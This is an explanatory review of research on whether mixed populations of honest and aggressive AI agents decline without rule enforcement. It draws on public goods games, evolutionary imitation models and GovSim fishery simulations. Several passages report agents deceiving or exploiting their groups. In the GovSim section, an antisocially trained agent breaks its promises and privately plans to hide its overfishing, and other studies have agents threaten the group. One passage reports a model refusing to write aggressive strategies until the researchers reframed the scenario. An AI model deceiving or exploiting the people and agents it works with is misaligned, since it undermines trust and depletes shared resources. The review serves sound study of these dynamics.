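# Governance without enforcement in mixed populations of AI agents

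## What the question means and why exploitation can spread

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions over many steps. It may trade on a market, draw on a shared computing service or write software alongside other agents, often with little supervision from the person who deployed it. A mixed population contains both honest agents, which keep the rules or contribute to the common good, and aggressive agents, which gain at the expense of others. This mixture can arise because users gave their agents different instructions, because some agents follow a fixed script, or because they run on different models.

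*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. Many assistants built on large language models (LLMs), each working for a different user, send requests to one online service with a limit on its traffic. Each assistant can hold back or take as much as it can get. If too many take all they can, the service slows down for everyone, including those that held back. In a similar way, programs competing to download training data for LLMs have already overloaded small code-hosting websites and knocked some offline.

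The question is whether a mixed population of AI agents gets worse over time when nobody enforces rules. "Worse" can refer to cooperation, meaning how many agents contribute or hold back, or to welfare, meaning the population's total or average payoff. If either is low in the first round and stays low, the outcome is bad but is not a decline, and it needs a different explanation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, a summary of discussions at a June 2024 research retreat, noted that most work dealt with agents of similar capabilities and described mixed groups as understudied.

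"Without enforcement" covers two situations. In the first, there are no rules, and the agents are guided only by their goals and payoffs. In the second, there is a stated rule, meaning the agents have been told that an action is prohibited, but nothing happens to an agent that does it anyway. Enforcement means detecting a breach and then either blocking the action or imposing a sanction on the agent, such as a fine, a suspension or removal from the group. Both detection and response are necessary. If a monitor logs every breach but nobody acts on the log, the agents still have only a stated rule. The same is true if there is a schedule of fines but no way to find out who broke the rule. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly wrote that governing agents requires being able to identify them, track them and respond to what they do.

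The middle condition matters when interpreting experiments. If a study compares only a population with no rules and one with enforced rules, any improvement could come from the penalties or just from telling the agents what they ought not to do.

### Four agents and a common pool

Economists usually study the conflict between private and common interest with a public goods game. Take four agents with 20 tokens each. Each decides how many tokens to put into a common pool; the experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, whatever each of them put in. An agent's payoff is therefore

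payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of all four

since 1.6 divided by four is 0.4. If agents either give everything or keep everything, only five outcomes are possible.

| Agents that give | Payoff of a giver | Payoff of a keeper | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 29 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 26 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 23 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 20 |

If all four agents give, each ends with 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 tokens instead, it ends with 44 and the other three end with 24. An agent always gains 12 by keeping, whatever the others do, because it holds on to 20 tokens and loses only the 8 that would have come back to it from the pool. Four agents that count only their own payoffs will therefore keep their tokens and end with 20 each, though all of them would have preferred 32. A member that takes its share of the pool while contributing little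 or nothing is a free rider.

The temptation to keep tokens grows with group size. With the same multiplier and seven agents, an agent that gives its 20 tokens gets back fewer than 5, so it would gain about 15 by keeping them. With 64 agents, it gets back half a token. If every agent gives, each still gains 12 tokens, regardless of group size.

The table also shows why a mixture of givers and keepers does not by itself make welfare decline. Let x be the fraction of agents that give. Average welfare is 20 + 12x, so if three quarters of the population give, the average is 29 in the first round and still 29 in the hundredth if the same agents keep giving. The givers are worse off than the keepers in every round, which may well be unfair, but average welfare stays the same. It falls over time only if there is a change in the mix of strategies, the behaviour of the honest agents, the size of the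 resource or the size of the population.

### How a decline gets going

Suppose first that agents, or the users who set them up, copy whichever strategy earns the most. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, a study of how norms spread among software agents, models this with a simple rule in which each strategy's new share of the population is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Biologists use such rules to model reproduction, but they work equally well for imitation.

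In a large population that forms random groups of four every round and starts with 75 percent givers, a giver earns 26 on average, a keeper 38, and the population as a whole 29. Under the rule, the new share of givers is 0.75 × 26 / 29, or 67 percent. It falls to 58 percent after two rounds of copying, 24 percent after five and less than 4 percent after eight, by which time average welfare has dropped from 29 to just over 20. Keepers spread because they earn more at every step and others copy them, without any agent becoming greedier. The keepers' own payoff falls from 38 to about 21 as givers become rare.

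However, copying favours whichever strategies earn the highest payoffs, and selfish strategies do not earn the most in every setting. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, selfish strategies took over in groups of 64, but did so less completely in groups of four in two of the three games. This is probably because a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators by chance, and they do well enough for others to copy them. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of arrangements that might sustain cooperation among language models, similarly found that with such an arrangement in place, copying by payoff reduced the share of the models that occasionally defected.

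Honest agents may also change their behaviour without copying anyone. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had people play the same game as above for ten rounds. When players could not punish one another, between 53 and 75 percent gave nothing in the last round. They saw only their group's total after each round, so they could not see a successful free rider to imitate.

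Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, looked for the cause in an experiment with 140 students in Zurich, using the same payoffs. Each student stated how much they would give for every average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20 tokens. About 55 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23 percent gave nothing whatever the others gave, 12 percent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and the remaining 10 percent fitted no pattern. The same students also played ten rounds in groups that were reshuffled each round, and contributions fell in all six sessions.

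Contributions decline because people, on average, only partly match what others contribute. Imagine four agents that all start by giving 20 and then give four fifths of the previous round's average. Contributions run 20, 16, 12.8, 10.2 and so on, and by the tenth round each agent gives less than 3, even though none of them is a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter likewise conclude from their data that contributions would decline even if everyone were an imperfect conditional cooperator. So a decline in a mixed population is, by itself, weak evidence that the aggressive agents caused it. The evidence would be stronger if an all-honest population held steady under the same conditions.

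It is unclear whether language models behave like the students, and the answer seems to depend on the model. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game in which they could choose to join an institution with rewards and punishments. Some models sustained high contributions, some fluctuated, some gradually contributed less, and some stuck to one strategy whatever happened. An agent that sticks to one strategy will neither retaliate against a free rider nor give up on the group. Honest agents may also be able to leave, and if they do, the remaining agents share a smaller pool.

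A decline can also happen without any agent changing its behavior, if the resource they depend on runs down. One of the games in Willis and colleagues works like a forest. In each round, an aggressive agent cuts its full per-head share of the standing stock and a restrained agent cuts half of that. What is left then regrows, up to a maximum. If all the agents are restrained, the forest stays full. If only half are, the stock falls from 100 percent to 63, 42, 29 and 21 percent over four rounds, and it keeps falling. If three quarters are restrained, the stock also falls at first but settles at about 44 percent. The threshold between continued decline and recovery to a stable level is two thirds restrained, and populations just above and just below it would look much the same in the early rounds.

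The population can also shrink where agents that earn too little drop out, which may hurt or help cooperation. *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation* (Waite, Cannistra and Shou, 2015) describes how defectors in biological populations can use up a common good and cause a collapse. Sometimes the collapse helps the cooperators, because the few survivors are spread unevenly. Some places then contain mostly cooperators, and those places outgrow the rest.

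### What a sanction has to achieve

The standard account of deterrence comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offence as an ordinary choice: a person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the first approximation in numbers. A fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters like a certain loss of $100. An agent that cares only about its payoff will therefore keep the rule if

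probability of a sanction × size of the sanction ≥ gain from the breach

In the four-agent game the gain is 12, so a fine of 12 is enough if every breach is detected. If the chance of detection is one in two, the fine must be 24, and if it is one in four, the fine must be 48. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used the same inequality to design penalties for language-model firms in a simulated market.

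A keeper with no savings could not pay a fine of 48, because an agent can earn at most 44 in one round. The penalty would have to come out of earlier or later earnings. A two-round suspension would be enough, at 32 tokens a round, provided that the agent earns nothing in the meantime. If fines can take only the current round's payoff, the chance of being caught must be at least 27 percent to deter keeping when everyone else gives. When everyone else keeps, a keeper earns only 20, so the chance must be at least 60 percent. Enforcement by fines is therefore harder to start in a population where cooperation has already collapsed than to maintain in one where it has not.

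In the formula, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the fine, but in practice the effects may differ. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability has more effect than changing the punishment. Stigler points to another limit on severity, which is that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. But detection costs money, and Stigler considers this the decisive reason why no society enforces its laws completely.

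If nobody enforces a stated rule, the probability of being fined is zero, so the expected fine is zero whatever its size. For an agent that counts only payoffs, this is the same as having no rule. A stated rule might still matter for two reasons. First, developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model may obey a prohibition that carries no penalty. The inequality describes what is sufficient to restrain a purely self-interested agent, and other agents may need less. Second, agents act on the probability they expect, which may differ from the true one. A threat may therefore work for a while on agents that have not yet seen a breach go unpunished, but compliance would probably erode as they observe unpunished breaches.

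Participants can impose sanctions themselves, without an authority. Fehr and Gächter also ran their game in a version where players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point took a tenth off the target's payoff for the round, at a cost that rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Average contributions then stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment, and in groups that kept the same members, 82.5 percent of players gave all 20 tokens in the final round. A purely self-interested player would never have paid to punish, since the others share the benefit. This enforcement is itself a public good, so agents can free-ride on it.

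The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how real communities deal with this problem by comparing fisheries, irrigation systems and forests that their users had sustained over long periods with others that had failed. The lasting ones typically had monitors, who were users themselves or accountable to them, and graduated sanctions, which started very low and rose for repeat offenders. The low first penalty conflicts with the arithmetic above, where a small fine and patchy detection deter nobody. It makes more sense if most users will cooperate as long as others do, and mainly need to see that somebody is watching. Ostrom also reported a field experiment in Colombia in which villagers showed less restraint under an outside rule with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection than when they could talk face to face with no rule.

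### What "aggressive" can mean

Studies of mixed populations define an aggressive agent differently, so their results are not always comparable. Willis and colleagues defined aggression by instruction, asking models to write strategies that were "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". The models interpreted this differently. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of selfish strategies from Google's Gemini still achieved good welfare, while similar groups from OpenAI's GPT came close to the worst possible result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no such instruction, and instead counted an agent as a free rider afterwards if it had contributed 5 tokens or fewer out of 20.

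Agents that contribute little may differ in how honest they are about it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a public goods experiment in which two models mostly defected when left to themselves. Grok cooperated 16 percent of the time and Qwen never did. Grok was open about defecting, with a deception rate of 0.9 percent, whereas Qwen made 143 explicit promises about its contributions and broke 13.3 percent of them. A fine on low contributions would affect both models, but a penalty for breaking promises would fall almost entirely on Qwen and let Grok keep its tokens.

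## No rules: populations in which successful strategies are copied

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, ran an early test of copying by payoff with language models. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, to write strategies for a repeated game, then let the kinds of strategy that earned higher payoffs spread through a population. There were no rules or penalties, so a player could respond to a hostile partner only by refusing to cooperate with it.

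The game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and a strategy could respond to everything its partner had done so far.

Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into short programs. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive programs cooperated in less than a third of rounds. The cooperative and neutral ones were hard to tell apart because both usually opened by cooperating and then did roughly what the partner had just done. Claude often declined to write an aggressive strategy when the scenario involved academics hiding findings from a colleague, until the researchers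 moved the scenario to commercial engineering.

The simulated population had 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. Each player played every other player, using a random program of its attitude for each match. The simulation then copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. An attitude that died out could not come back, and the process continued until all 12 players had the same attitude.

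If attitude did not affect payoffs, each attitude would take over in proportion to its starting share. Four aggressive players out of 12 would take over in 33 percent of runs, and eight would take over in 67 percent. The table gives the share of 100 runs that ended with only aggressive players. "Refined" means the model criticised its own strategy and rewrote it.

| Strategies | Start with 4 aggressive of 12 (chance: 33%) | Start with 8 aggressive of 12 (chance: 67%) |
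|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, first draft | 14% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4o, refined | 19% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first draft | 4% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refined | 16% | 50% |

Aggression never did better than chance here. The 66 percent for ChatGPT-4o looks alarming, but it only matches the aggressive players' head start.

The average payoffs show why the starting mix mattered so much. With ChatGPT-4o's first drafts and a balanced start, a cooperative player earned about 2.47 points a round and an aggressive one 2.08. With eight aggressive players, both types earned 1.94. With one more, aggressive players would have earned more than cooperative ones, because aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against each other while cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against them. Cooperative strategies scored well mainly against each other, and they seldom met in a mostly aggressive population.

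Welfare therefore usually rose in the balanced populations without enforcement. It started at about 2.3 points a round and ended close to 3 in the 86 percent of runs that the cooperative or neutral players won.

### Why a second draft helped the aggressive strategies

Refining raised the scores of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies from 2.09 to 2.57 points a round against cooperative ones, and from 1.81 to 2.20 against each other. They scored higher because they cooperated more, which raised their cooperative opponents' scores even more, from 1.55 to 2.53.

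This is why the takeover rates for ChatGPT-4o moved in opposite directions. When the population started balanced, the cooperative players' lead in earnings shrank from 19 to 13 percent and takeovers rose slightly, though with 100 runs the rise could be due to chance. When it started with an aggressive majority, the cooperative players went from earning the same as the aggressive players to earning 13 percent more, and takeovers fell. With Claude, the cooperative players' lead from a balanced start fell from about 65 to 23 percent, and takeovers became more frequent for both starting populations.

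The effect is more consistent in newer models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using 500 runs per setting. A companion study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), did the same with four Chinese models. From a balanced start, aggression took over in at most 27 percent of runs, still below chance. But refining raised the takeover rate for all eight models, from both starting mixes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an aggressive majority, the rate rose from 12 to 59 percent.

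In the first drafts from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, the aggressive strategies never cooperated, so their opponents stopped cooperating too, and the strategies earned about 1 point a round against every opponent. They took over in 1 percent of runs from a balanced start. The refined strategies cooperated often enough to earn 2.4 points a round against cooperative opponents, and they took over in 12 percent of runs.

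A takeover by refined aggressive strategies also lowers payoffs less than a takeover by first drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first-draft aggressive strategies earned 1 point a round against each other, and the refined ones earned 2.43. If populations without aggressive players end up at about 3 points, the average final payoff starting from an aggressive majority would be about 2.8 with first drafts and 2.7 with refined strategies, even though the refined strategies took over much more often. Takeover rates alone are a poor guide to welfare because strategies labelled "aggressive" can behave so differently.

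Mistakes were a bigger threat to cooperation than refining. In some runs, each action had a 10 percent chance of flipping to its opposite. Willis and colleagues suggest that this protects mild aggression, because the case for retaliating is weaker when a defection might be an accident. In the two reruns, such noise increased aggressive takeovers from a balanced start for every model and prompt style. The takeover rate for Qwen3-Max's first drafts rose from 1 to 44 percent, well above chance. So cooperation survived without enforcement partly because players could see exactly what their partners had done.

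### Groups of four and groups of 64

In a two-player match, a player that stops cooperating hurts only the partner that provoked it, but in a larger group it also hurts players who did nothing wrong. The 2026 study by Willis and colleagues moved from pairs to groups in which players saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not target their retaliation.

It used three games, each with a choice between cooperating and defecting in every round:

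- The public goods game follows the earlier example, but each player has one token and the pool doubles. Everyone ends up with 2 tokens if all cooperate and 1 if nobody does.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 tokens if at least half the group contributes, and those that kept their own token have that as well. Contributions beyond half are wasted.
- The common pool game is the forest from the previous section, where cooperating means cutting half as much.

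Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies. Strategies were labelled "Selfish" if they were written in response to one of the four selfish instructions quoted earlier, and "Collective" if the instruction was "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial". In tests of the public goods strategies, Claude's Collective strategies cooperated 68 percent of the time and its Selfish strategies 8 percent. The difference was smaller for Gemini, whose Collective strategies cooperated 39 percent of the time and Selfish strategies 14 percent.

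The simulation had 512 users, split evenly at the start over the six combinations of model and attitude. In each generation the users' agents played four games in groups. Every user then looked at another user at random and might switch to that user's model and attitude. The chance of switching was one half if the two had earned the same, and higher if the other had earned more. A user that switched got a fresh strategy of the new type. Occasionally a model or attitude changed at random, so no type disappeared for good. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations each, and averaged the last 100 generations.

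Welfare efficiency in the table places average payoffs on a scale from the worst possible result, 0 percent, to the best, 100 percent.

| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare efficiency | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT Selfish (38%) |
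| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT Selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini Collective (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude Selfish (38%) |

Half the users were Collective at the start, so the groups of 64 show a real decline in all three games. In the public goods game, 4 percent means that users ended with about 1.04 tokens a round, compared with 1 if nobody had ever cooperated.

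Groups of 64 scored higher in the collective-risk game, at 23 percent, but did no better than if nobody had contributed. The scale starts at the worst possible result, which comes when just under half the group contributes and the money is lost. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps a token, which is about 24 percent on this scale.

Groups of four did much better in the public goods and common pool games. In the common pool game, the Collective share rose slightly above its starting level. In the collective risk game, small groups had higher welfare than large ones, but the Collective share still fell to 18 percent.

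Zúñiga Bolívar noted that these results seem to conflict with the cooperative outcomes in the two-player tournaments, and left open whether the copying rule or the size of the population was responsible. Population size cannot fully explain the difference, because the 2026 study got opposite results in groups of four and groups of 64 while keeping the population at 512 users. *CoopEval* adds evidence that the effect of copying depends on whether players meet repeatedly. On a scale from 0 percent for universal defection to 100 percent for full cooperation, copying the higher-scoring models lowered welfare from 7 to 2 percent in one-shot games, but raised it from 59 to 99 percent when the same players met repeatedly.

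### Why small groups protected cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, in which the high earnings of groups made up only of Collective agents outweigh what those agents lose in mixed groups.

Selection between groups requires groups that differ from one another, and small groups differ more. If 512 users form random groups of four and half of them are Collective, about 8 of the 128 groups will be entirely Collective and another 8 entirely Selfish. If they form eight groups of 64, nearly every group will have between 24 and 40 Collective members, and an all-Collective group will practically never occur. The groups then differ too little for selection between them to have much effect.

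Chance differences between groups are not enough on their own for cooperation to spread. In a public goods game with four players, cooperating costs an agent one token and returns half a token to it. Agents that always cooperate therefore earn half a token less per round, on average, than agents that always defect, even counting the groups that happen to contain many cooperators. Collective agents also need to stop cooperating when others exploit them.

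Collective agents cooperate in the first round and continue only if everyone else in their group did too, while Selfish agents always defect. If half the population is Collective and agents play 20 rounds in groups of four, a Collective agent earns about 22.6 tokens on average and a Selfish agent 20.8. Collective agents earn a little less than Selfish ones in the first round of every mixed group, but one in eight of them is in a fully Collective group and earns 2 tokens in every round. In groups of 64, fully Collective groups almost never form. Collective agents then earn 20.0 tokens and Selfish agents 21.0, so the Collective strategy dies out in large groups even though it spreads in small ones.

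The real strategies were less strict than this. Gemini's typical Collective strategy in the public goods game roughly amounted to cooperating only if all three other players had cooperated, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to cooperating if at least one had. The more forgiving approach sustains cooperation in mixed groups, but an agent using it also keeps giving to free riders for longer.

As in the earlier example, the temptation to keep tokens also grows with group size, because contributing costs a net half token in a group of four and nearly a full token in a group of 64. The collapse in large groups therefore comes partly from this stronger temptation and partly from the loss of competition between groups, and the experiment did not separate the two. A version that kept the net cost of contributing the same at both sizes would show how much each matters.

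The collective risk game rewards different behaviour, which may be why small groups did not protect Collective users there. Once half the group contributes, the others can keep their tokens without harming the outcome. Collective strategies tended to contribute anyway, so a Selfish agent in a mostly Collective group earned 3 tokens a round while the contributors earned 2. A group of only Collective agents also wasted tokens on unneeded contributions, which reduced its advantage over other groups.

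Who copies whom also affects cooperation. Users in the 2026 study compared themselves with individuals from the whole population. *When groups attract* (2026), a theoretical study of cooperation in networks of overlapping groups, found that group-based imitation promoted cooperation more than the other copying rules it compared. Cooperation had the greatest advantage when groups were of intermediate size.

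### How much depends on the copying rule

The results varied a lot with how strongly users responded to differences in payoff, a setting the experimenters chose. In public goods games with groups of four, welfare efficiency was 71 percent when users responded weakly, 65 percent in the main experiment and 49 percent when they responded strongly. With groups of 64, it was 19, 4 and 1 percent respectively. Large groups still did worse than small ones at every setting and in every game. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four made almost no difference.

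The common pool game in groups of four had the opposite result. Under strong selection, the Collective share fell from 56 to 12 percent, yet welfare rose from 91 to 94 percent. Nearly nine in ten users ended up with Gemini's Selfish strategies, which harvested sustainably enough in small groups to do well. Like the refined aggressive strategies in the two-player game, these strategies could take over almost the entire population without lowering welfare.

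*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) simulated a similar rule with simple hand-written strategies. Raising the stakes by multiplying all the payoffs was alone enough for unconditional defectors to take over almost completely, because larger payoff gaps make users more likely to switch. If real users behave this way, cooperation that lasts at low stakes may fail at high ones.

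Copying can also make things worse in a population with no aggressive agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents answer arithmetic questions for pay. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose instructions were altered copies of a successful agent's. When the market charged agents for the length of their answers and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent over 25 rounds. When it fined them for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94 percent. The agents never learned how the market paid them, and all ran on the same model. A control that replaced agents at random showed no significant change, so selection caused the fall. Agents that worked through problems wrote longer answers and were charged more for them.

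Both studies by Willis and colleagues leave out things that could slow or prevent a decline. The agents' programs are fixed before play starts, so an agent can react to what others do but cannot rethink its approach. It can only cooperate or defect, not contribute a little, negotiate or leave the group. In the 2026 study it also cannot recognise a repeat offender, although many online services give each user an account with a history. Simulated users switch models whenever another looks more profitable, but Willis and colleagues note that real users have brand loyalties and switching costs. Slower switching would delay a collapse in large groups, but the weak-selection results suggest it would not prevent one.

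## No rules: a shared resource that can run out

In other experiments, language models manage a renewable resource directly, choosing how much to take and talking to one another between rounds. Most of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to test whether groups of agents could sustain such a resource without an outside authority.

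In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If each agent catches 12 tons instead, the lake is empty in the third month.

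| Month | Stock at start | Catch | Left over | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The agents catch 160 tons in total, when they could have caught 600 over the year. The collapse speeds up because they keep trying to take 60 tons a month while the sustainable catch, which is half the current stock, falls from 50 tons to 40 and then 20. They could still refill the lake in month 2 by catching 6 tons each, but by month 3 they would have to stop fishing for a month first.

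### GovSim then and now

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with copies of the same model playing all five agents. Besides the lake, they tested scenarios with a pasture and a polluted river, using the same arithmetic. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. Most models never did, and many used it up in the first month.

Miscalculation seems to explain much of the failure of these agents, which had not been told to be greedy. When the researchers asked models to pick a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Reminding agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount added four months to average survival. Piatti and colleagues describe this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind, but the reminder also contained the sustainable figure,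 so the agents had less to calculate. Conversation also helped. Among the four most successful models, agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 percent compared with agents that could.

Several later models pass the original test. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake stocked for 12 months in every run, while GPT-4o-mini emptied it almost at once. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) reported perfect survival for groups of four GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini agents. Success also depends on the payoffs. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 rounds of a similar game in which the group earned most if nobody took anything.

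Not all newer models succeed, however. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added a survival requirement to the fishery. An agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out if its catch and savings cannot cover that. Among groups that could talk but not pass laws, 52.5 percent lasted the year without anyone starving. GPT-5.4 Mini did so in all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. When the lake's capacity shrank to 56 tons, too little to feed five agents from fishing alone, no group lasted the year without a starvation.

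*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied scarcity more gradually. Four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared reserve that replenished itself. They could not communicate and were told to keep their own supply running. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its fastest rate of regrowth, but ran it down when demand was 20 percent higher than that rate. The researchers calculated that even self-interested agents would have preserved it if they had valued later rounds enough. Scarcity can therefore cause a decline in a population with no aggressive members.

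### One greedy agent among honest ones

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, started with five copies of Qwen3-32B that sustained the GovSim lake on their own in every run. They then trained other copies on invented documents about the people who use AI. In the documents for "antisocial" copies, users mostly want to exploit others, while in those for "prosocial" copies, users mostly want to help. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own long-term income in the game.

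| Group of five | Runs lasting 12 months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four ordinary, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four ordinary, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| All prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| All antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

The antisocial agent caught 23 tons on average in the first month, while the others caught 10 each. When the others objected, it promised to do better, but it exceeded the promised catch in 82 percent of the months after a promise. In one run it agreed to a limit of 10 tons and then planned to take 12, reasoning privately that it could explain away such a small excess. The lake collapsed in month four. The mixed groups still lasted longer than the all-antisocial groups, and the all-prosocial groups did worse than the ordinary ones.

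Other kinds of aggression had similar effects. Kulshreshtha and colleagues replaced one of four agents with another that followed a plan to overfish, deceive, threaten or otherwise exploit the group. Average survival fell from 12 months to 6.0 for GPT-5-mini and 5.2 for GPT-4.1-mini. Open greed emptied the lake fastest, while deception took longer. Piatti and colleagues had a selfish newcomer join four GPT-4o agents after three months, and the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In one of the successful runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

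Persuasion works better on an agent that has made a mistake. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini, which tended to catch 20 tons in the first month, before the agents had talked. When a DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10 tons, GPT-4o-mini agreed and usually kept to it. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek agents, the fish lasted 12 months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, they lasted that long in one run out of three, and with three they never did.

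The stock left after that first catch probably explains much of the difference. If the DeepSeek agents take 10 tons each, the lake recovers to 80 tons with one overfisher, 60 with two and only 40 with three. At 40 tons, the sustainable catch is 4 tons each. Talk can therefore come too late even when it persuades everyone, and the honest agents also have to cut back enough for the stock to recover. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months on average, and 69 percent of their catches exceeded the sustainable level.

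### When altruists starve

In the original GovSim, an agent that catches too little only loses income. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a fishing village where such an agent can starve. Ten agents share a lake, and each must eat a fixed amount every round. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, when the first agent starves or after 50 rounds. Agents choose an effort between 0 and 1, and their catch is proportional to their effort and to the stock. They must learn for themselves how effort affects the lake.

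If R fish remain after the harvest, the stock in the next round is

R + rR(1 − R/K)

where K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. Regrowth is fastest when the lake is half full, because an almost empty lake has few fish to breed and a full one has no room for more. In the simulation K was 300. In the "rich" setting, with r = 0.6, a half-full lake gains 45 fish a round, or 4.5 per agent. In the "harsh" setting, with r = 0.2, it gains 15, or 1.5 per agent.

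Here "selfish" and "altruistic" describe an agent's starting strategy. A selfish agent might begin with "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and an altruistic one with "Preserve the lake for future generations". The agents in a village were all altruistic, all selfish, or half of each. Gupta and colleagues ran each combination ten times with seven language models, and 100 times with simple scripted agents.

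| Agents | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Altruistic villages lasted longest | Mixed villages lasted longest; altruists could starve by fishing too little |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Altruistic villages lasted longer | Often reached the 50-round limit, especially from a selfish start |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Altruistic villages lasted longer | About 30 rounds, largely regardless of the starting mix |
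| Smaller models | Early collapse whatever the mix | Selfish villages lasted longer; altruists sometimes starved |

In the rich lake, mixed villages had an advantage when the agents were scripted, and these agents copied the strategies of better-off neighbours. Gupta and colleagues suggest that mixed villages found a good level of fishing sooner because they had more variety to select from. Mixed villages of language models were not consistently the best. The models saw how others were doing, but they did not copy strategies directly and stayed closer to their starting instructions.

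The choice of model affected survival time much more than the share of altruists did. In the rich lake, the model accounted for 28 percent of the variation and the share of altruists for 2 percent. The policies that agents proposed may help explain why. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by recommending full effort. DeepSeek-R1 cut its recommendation to 0.6 by round 10 and later tried slightly higher levels, while GPT-4o took until round 30 to reach 0.6 and then stayed there.

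These results suggest that mixing honest and aggressive agents doesn't always cause decline. Whether extra fishing does harm depends on how close the agents' total catch already is to what the lake can replace. The ordinary agents in Kumar and colleagues' study took exactly the 50 tons the lake could replace, so any additional catch reduced the stock. In a rich lake where altruists fish too little, others can take more without doing harm, and the altruists may avoid starving by following their example. Similarly, in Rehm's fishery, groups of Mistral Large 3 never overfished and the lake survived every run, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end.

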